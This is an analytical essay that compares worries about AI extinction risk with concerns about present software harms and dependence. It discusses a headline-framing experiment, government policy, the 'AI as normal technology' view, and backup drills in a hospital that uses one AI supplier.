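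Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

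Participants in the February experiment then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the May experiment rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be if they happened. Those in the June experiment rated all three.

| Rating | Experiment | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
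| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, we would still expect three or four to pass that threshold by luck, which is why the adjusted values matter.

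If reading about extinction distracted people from AI's immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the impact rating in May did, and the drop narrowly missed the threshold. It did not recur in the larger June experiment. A small distracting effect is still possible, but in most of these comparisons people who read about extinction became slightly more worried about immediate harms, if their views changed at all. Participants also consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

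Reading five headlines is much less exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants answered immediately afterwards. Public concern may also be the wrong thing to measure, because people can worry more about every problem at once, while a ministry has a limited budget. If a regulator has twelve engineers who can examine AI systems and assigns them all to the most advanced models, nobody is left to inspect the software that decides benefit claims, even if voters care about it as much as before.

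Public warnings about extinction may not work very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced sustained public pressure, and that people respond more to nearer dangers, such as job loss or damage to mental health. Jacob Coxon's accusation against the AI companies in September 2026 showed that a warning of extinction can at least attract enormous attention for a few days. Klainerman expects the accusation to start a movement, similar to climate activism, that demands a halt to AI research, but it is too early to know whether the interest will last.

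### What governments have done

O'Sullivan's better evidence comes from laws and public bodies. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its strictest requirements on companies training very large models. Britain created a taskforce on frontier AI, now the AI Security Institute, to study extreme risks. The European Union's AI Act covers present harms but also has a section on risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

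The European law suggests that legislators can deal with both in one statute. The American order suggests that both can also be revoked at once, since President Trump's revocation of it in January 2025 removed the passages on discrimination along with the rules for large models.

The British institute fits O'Sullivan's account better. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. However, the institute's priorities included cyberattacks and fraud, which are also present harms, so speculation about superintelligence was not the only concern put ahead of bias.

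Settling the matter would require comparing budgets, staff and parliamentary time before and after these warnings became prominent, which O'Sullivan does not do. His examples show that governments have devoted effort to future systems, but not that they would otherwise have devoted it to warehouse workers.

### Putting up with bad software

Lanier complained in 2000 that people who expect computers to become superhuman are "willing to accept obvious flaws in present software" for the sake of a future that may never arrive. He saw a practical advantage in not believing in AI, because sceptics would demand better programs, but he supported his argument with examples rather than measurements.

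Waiting for better AI is sometimes sensible. Suppose a hospital could spend £300,000 repairing its old records system and save £100,000 a year. The hospital would lose £100,000 on the repair if an AI system replaced the old one in two years, but gain £200,000 if the replacement took five. A manager who believed an overconfident forecast of two years would leave the system unrepaired, and staff would have to work with its faults for all five.

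Many organisations tolerate bad software whatever they believe about the future of AI, though. A buyer can ignore a program's faults if it suffers few consequences from them. The Post Office, for example, had little reason to fix Horizon's errors while subpostmasters were paying for them.

High hopes for AI can also lead people to repair old software. Anthropic, where many staff expect extremely capable AI, used its models to find bugs in open-source libraries and prove some of the libraries' security properties. Lanier's claim is probably true of some engineers and managers, but it explains only a small part of why bad software survives.

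### Who gets to be the guardian?

O'Sullivan's political argument is that companies gain authority by warning about the systems they build. If superintelligence is both dangerous and inevitable, they can act as "reluctant guardians" who need huge investment and little regulation. He thinks executives who say that nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us". Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can is useful to anyone who says progress can't be stopped.

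O'Sullivan's main example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company cared about profit and never about saving humanity. The episode shows that a board with the formal power to restrain a company can lose to its staff and its largest investor. It is much weaker evidence of what the staff believed, since people who feared superintelligence might still have wanted Altman in charge of it.

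A warning that serves a company's interests can still be true. O'Sullivan's account fits the events of 2026 less well, because Coxon used the danger of superintelligence to attack the companies, and politicians responded by discussing tighter oversight. Altman himself now wants governments to limit self-improving AI.

Such limits could still benefit the companies that already lead. El Louadi fears regulatory capture, in which the dominant firms become the only ones that governments trust on safety and so escape rules on competition and privacy. The effect depends largely on how legislators write the rule. An expensive licence would shut out small rivals and add little scrutiny of the leaders, while a duty to let independent inspectors examine the largest training runs would fall mainly on the leaders.

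Refusing to discuss advanced AI also has risks. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that the political left has mostly mocked or ignored AI and has left the debate about its future to the right. The article quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called this abdication "a generational mistake". Achiam works for an AI company, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If critics of AI companies dismiss every forecast, the companies will have more say over how people respond to the forecasts that turn out to be right.

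O'Sullivan wants critics to stay involved. He proposes citizens' assemblies with real authority over local uses of AI, a say for workers in the software that manages them, and proof of safety before companies release a system. He also supports international limits on the most dangerous research, much as people who fear a singularity do.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a way to take AI seriously without basing policy on superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings, reorganize the work and retrain staff.

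For the same reason, they distinguish inventing an AI method from developing products and from the slow process by which organisations learn to use them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Some of the essay's evidence has dated quickly. It called AI's effect on real software engineering modest, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Change could still be slow elsewhere, since software companies can adopt new software more easily than courts or hospitals can.

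Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on *resilience*, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands. If almost everyone relies on a few models, one flaw can affect all of those users, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI develops. Others, such as releasing models openly and encouraging competition, would make society less dependent on a few suppliers, but they admit that these could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

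Their position has since moved a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress towards it, but they don't assume that it will produce superintelligence. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects.

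Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions on a chart by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to using it seriously. Someone who considers only the potential may say that superintelligence will soon cure almost every disease. Someone who considers only the obstacles may answer that clinical trials take years, without going further. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask next how regulators could make trials faster and still keep patients safe.

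Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They had argued in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it is neglected because it requires legislatures, agencies, companies and local bodies to cooperate for years, which the American government does badly. A restriction on AI companies looks easier because a president can impose it alone and the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. But they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so a restriction would provide only a short delay, which would do little good unless schools and hospitals used it to prepare.

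Their opponents expect AI itself to remove the obstacles. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years of 2025, after which present judgements about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Yet the two camps agreed on several policies in a joint article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025). Both support transparency and audits, and neither wants AI in autonomous control of critical systems or companies pursuing self-improving AI without outside monitoring.

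### Decisions that can't wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say that an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but they reject the argument that superintelligence makes all of these preparations unnecessary. According to that argument, if people fail to control superintelligence, nothing else will matter, and if they succeed, it can solve their other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work can wait. For example, there is little point in spending heavily on a manual search for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better.

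Other work can't wait, sometimes because the problem will arrive before AI can help. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and would then control the more capable AI that came later. Delay is also harmful when institutions change slowly. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn enough to judge an AI's output. Early rules can also last a very long time. The main treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years.

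People will accept some bargains only while they don't know who will win. Suppose the United States and China could agree to guarantee the loser of the AI race 20% of the world's future resources. If the value of resources to a country grows with the square root of its share, and all of them are worth 1, then a certain 20% is worth about 0.45 and a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. Both countries have reason to sign beforehand, but after one of them has won, it gains nothing by giving up a fifth.

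These arguments also apply well to ordinary software. While each supplier might still lose the market, suppliers may accept a rule that lets customers take their data elsewhere, but the eventual winner will oppose it. Hospital staff can keep practising a manual procedure with little effort, but once they have lost the skill, the hospital must train people from scratch. Talk of the singularity helps because it makes people ask what they should settle before a system becomes indispensable.

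MacAskill and Moorhouse want officials to start using advanced AI sooner, so that they will have good advice during rapid change. That could deepen the dependence on software that worries other people. An official who learns to question AI advice now may be better prepared than one who first encounters it in a crisis, but only if the office still employs people who can work without AI.

### How the remedies compare

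People who worry about software dependence and people who worry about runaway AI tend to propose different measures, which do not always help with both problems.

| Measure | Effect on software dependence | Effect on the danger from self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Practised backup procedures | Work continues during an outage | People can afford to switch an AI off |
| Several suppliers | One faulty update does less damage | More companies may race to build powerful AI |
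| Liability for harm | Suppliers have a reason to test, and victims may get paid | Weak if the damage exceeds what any company can pay |
| A right to challenge a computer's output | People can contest a wrong decision | Little direct effect, though people keep practising judgement |
| Openly available models | Customers can keep running a model if the supplier leaves | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
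| Limits on self-improving AI | Almost none | Could slow or prevent a runaway |

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that liability also has weaknesses, because victims often can't show what caused the harm and the fear of being sued can discourage useful products. A right to challenge the output needs supporting rules too. For example, the subpostmasters who disputed Horizon's figures couldn't see the records that might have proved them right.

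### A hospital with one AI supplier

A hospital might use one company's AI to write up consultations, plan staff rotas and warn doctors when a patient is getting worse. It should test the warnings before trusting them. Epic, a supplier of medical records software, sold a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already found.

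Several precautions would help the hospital and also reduce the danger from more capable AI. Staff could test the system on their own patients before relying on it and record every time they overruled it. The hospital could also forbid the AI to change a prescription without a clinician's approval, in line with the agreement in Asterisk to keep AI out of autonomous control of critical systems. The rule helps only if clinicians check each change before approving it.

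A regular drill without the AI would serve both aims best. Nurses would use paper charts, managers would write the rota, and doctors would look for sepsis themselves. If this slowed the whole hospital by a fifth for one day every three months, the hospital would lose less than one full day's work a year, or about 0.2% of the total. It could then keep working through an outage, and could obey an order to stop using a model that had become dangerous.

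Adding a second supplier is more complicated, because it protects the hospital only if the two companies use different models and data centres, and because staff must learn both systems. A model run on the hospital's own computers would give better protection against a supplier failing or withdrawing. But somebody must first release a capable model openly, which people who fear superintelligence may want to prevent.

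The hospital's security raises the same conflict. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals among the poorly defended organisations that should get AI help to find their own weaknesses. The most capable models would probably find the most weaknesses. If governments restrict those models, they will have to exempt hospitals and then stop criminals from using the exemption.

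Limiting self-improving AI and preparing the hospital for outages are separate tasks, and progress on one would do little or nothing for the other. They need not compete for much money, since the hospital would pay for its drills and a national agency would inspect the AI companies. They are more likely to compete for legislators' time and for engineers who can examine an advanced model. A minister who expects runaway self-improvement within two years would send most of those engineers to the AI companies, while one who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues would send more of them to hospitals.
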